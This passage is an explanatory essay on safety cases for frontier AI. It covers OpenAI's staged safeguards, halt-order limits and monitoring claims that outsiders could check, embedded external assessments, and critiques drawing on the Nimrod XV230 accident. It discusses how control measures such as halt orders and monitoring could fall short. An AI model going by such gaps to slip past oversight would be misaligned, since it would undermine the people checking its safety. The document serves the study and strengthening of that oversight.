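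OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out safeguards for three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. When staff start to use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, the safeguards must also address misuse by the public. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

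Each move to a new stage changes the operating domain. A model that behaved well in isolation gains access to the company's files when staff start using it, and millions of strangers can try to misuse it after release. A case would be bad if it applied the results from isolation to later stages as if nothing had changed.

An assessor also needs to know whether each claim is about the model, a safeguard or the deployment, because that affects who can check it. The last column of the table shows who could do so with the necessary access.

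| Claim | What it is about | Who outside OpenAI could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can find and exploit unknown security flaws | The model | Evaluators with access to the model and suitable test systems |
| Research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of a halt order | A safeguard | Assessors who can run tests inside the company |
| The model behaves as intended when staff use it | The model in one deployment | Assessors who can read the internal logs |
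| Protections limit misuse after release | Safeguards in another deployment | Researchers can attack the product, but need OpenAI's records to see how people use it |

The claim about security flaws comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), which reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A developer can argue that a weaker model is unable to do serious harm, and that argument largely holds wherever people use the model. Once a model is capable enough, the developer can no longer argue this, and the case depends on safeguards and the conditions of use. It therefore needs contracts between the parts.

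The 35-second limit is a good candidate for such a contract because an assessor can test it without understanding the model. If 299 halt orders at randomly chosen times all worked within the limit, the assessor could be 95% confident that more than 99% of such orders do. But the limit also has to be short enough for the danger involved. If 1,000 agents each take one action every five seconds, they take another 7,000 actions in 35 seconds. The limit also starts with the halt order, so it doesn't include the time it takes to notice the problem.

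In November 2026, OpenAI began letting outsiders examine some of these claims. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The protocols also cover conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees and publication of results.

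This gives outsiders a way to check claims about internal safeguards, but it is not certification, because OpenAI runs the reviews itself and decides whether a model moves to the next stage. In the EU, a manufacturer can't legally sell a machine if a notified body refuses to certify its learned safety system.

### The safety engineers' critique

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. In established industries, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Most of the frontier AI proposals it examines concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model, so the argument is essentially that the developer looked for problems and found none. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and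 test results are only part of the evidence for its safety.

For AI, this would mean recording why the developer chose particular training data or methods, and what hazards those choices created or removed. Feakins and colleagues also think that arguments about an organisation's culture may matter more as models become more capable and harder to understand, and they reject a suggestion that such arguments matter mainly for less capable systems.

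OpenAI's guidelines, published six months after the critique, partly address it by requiring documentation during training. They don't show whether the documentation changes any decisions. An assessor could ask for an example of a training run that OpenAI altered because of that documentation.

Another criticism is missing reasoning. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. If the evidence is that the model failed 50 hacking exercises, the assessor can't tell why those failures would rule out other attacks, or what would happen if a user gave the model better tools.

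Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing the case by stage, for example into a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at different stages affect each other. This is a fair objection to giving each stage's case its own verdict, but a less convincing one to all division, since they note that established safety cases analyse components as well as whole systems. A pretraining case could specify what later stages can rely on, such as the absence of certain dangerous material from the data. The deployment case would then have to show that fine-tuning and new tools had not undone the benefit.

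### Cases that confirm what their authors believe

Nancy Leveson has raised a more general objection, which applies to assurance cases in every industry. She argues that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Assessors are also prone to it, because a well-organised argument directs their attention to the hazards its author thought of.

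The standard example is Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely reached a hot-air duct after refuelling in flight. The fire thus also resulted from a harmful interaction between parts, because engineers had placed the duct too close to the fuel system. The aircraft had a recent safety case, in which this hazard was underestimated. In the official review in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left many hazards open or unclassified, and the independent adviser had supported the case without properly checking the reports.

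Feakins and colleagues call cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety." They see a related worry in the work of AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. But as the cyberattack template shows, if there is evidence without an argument, nobody has to explain why the evidence is relevant.

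One proposed remedy was to write a "risk case" instead, which would set out the dangers rather than argue for safety. A new name alone would not have made the Nimrod team examine the duct more carefully. Some AI researchers have since suggested reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues point out that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

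Leveson prefers that engineers try to show the system is unsafe, starting early enough for the results to change the design. Feakins and colleagues also want the case to be built from risk management done throughout development. The defeaters in Bloomfield and Rushby's method serve the same purpose within the argument, but the people writing the case can fill the list with objections they already know how to answer. The assessor should therefore add other defeaters and ask which of those on the list led to a change in the system. If none did, the search for flaws was probably not rigorous enough.

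A developer can also test the reviewers by planting errors in a copy of the case. If the reviewers find six of ten planted errors, they have probably missed about 40% of the real errors that are equally hard to spot. Such a test would have been useful for the Nimrod's adviser, who was independent on paper but did not do the checking. An assessor's independence also needs protection when the developer pays them or might later offer them a job, so the rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols matter.
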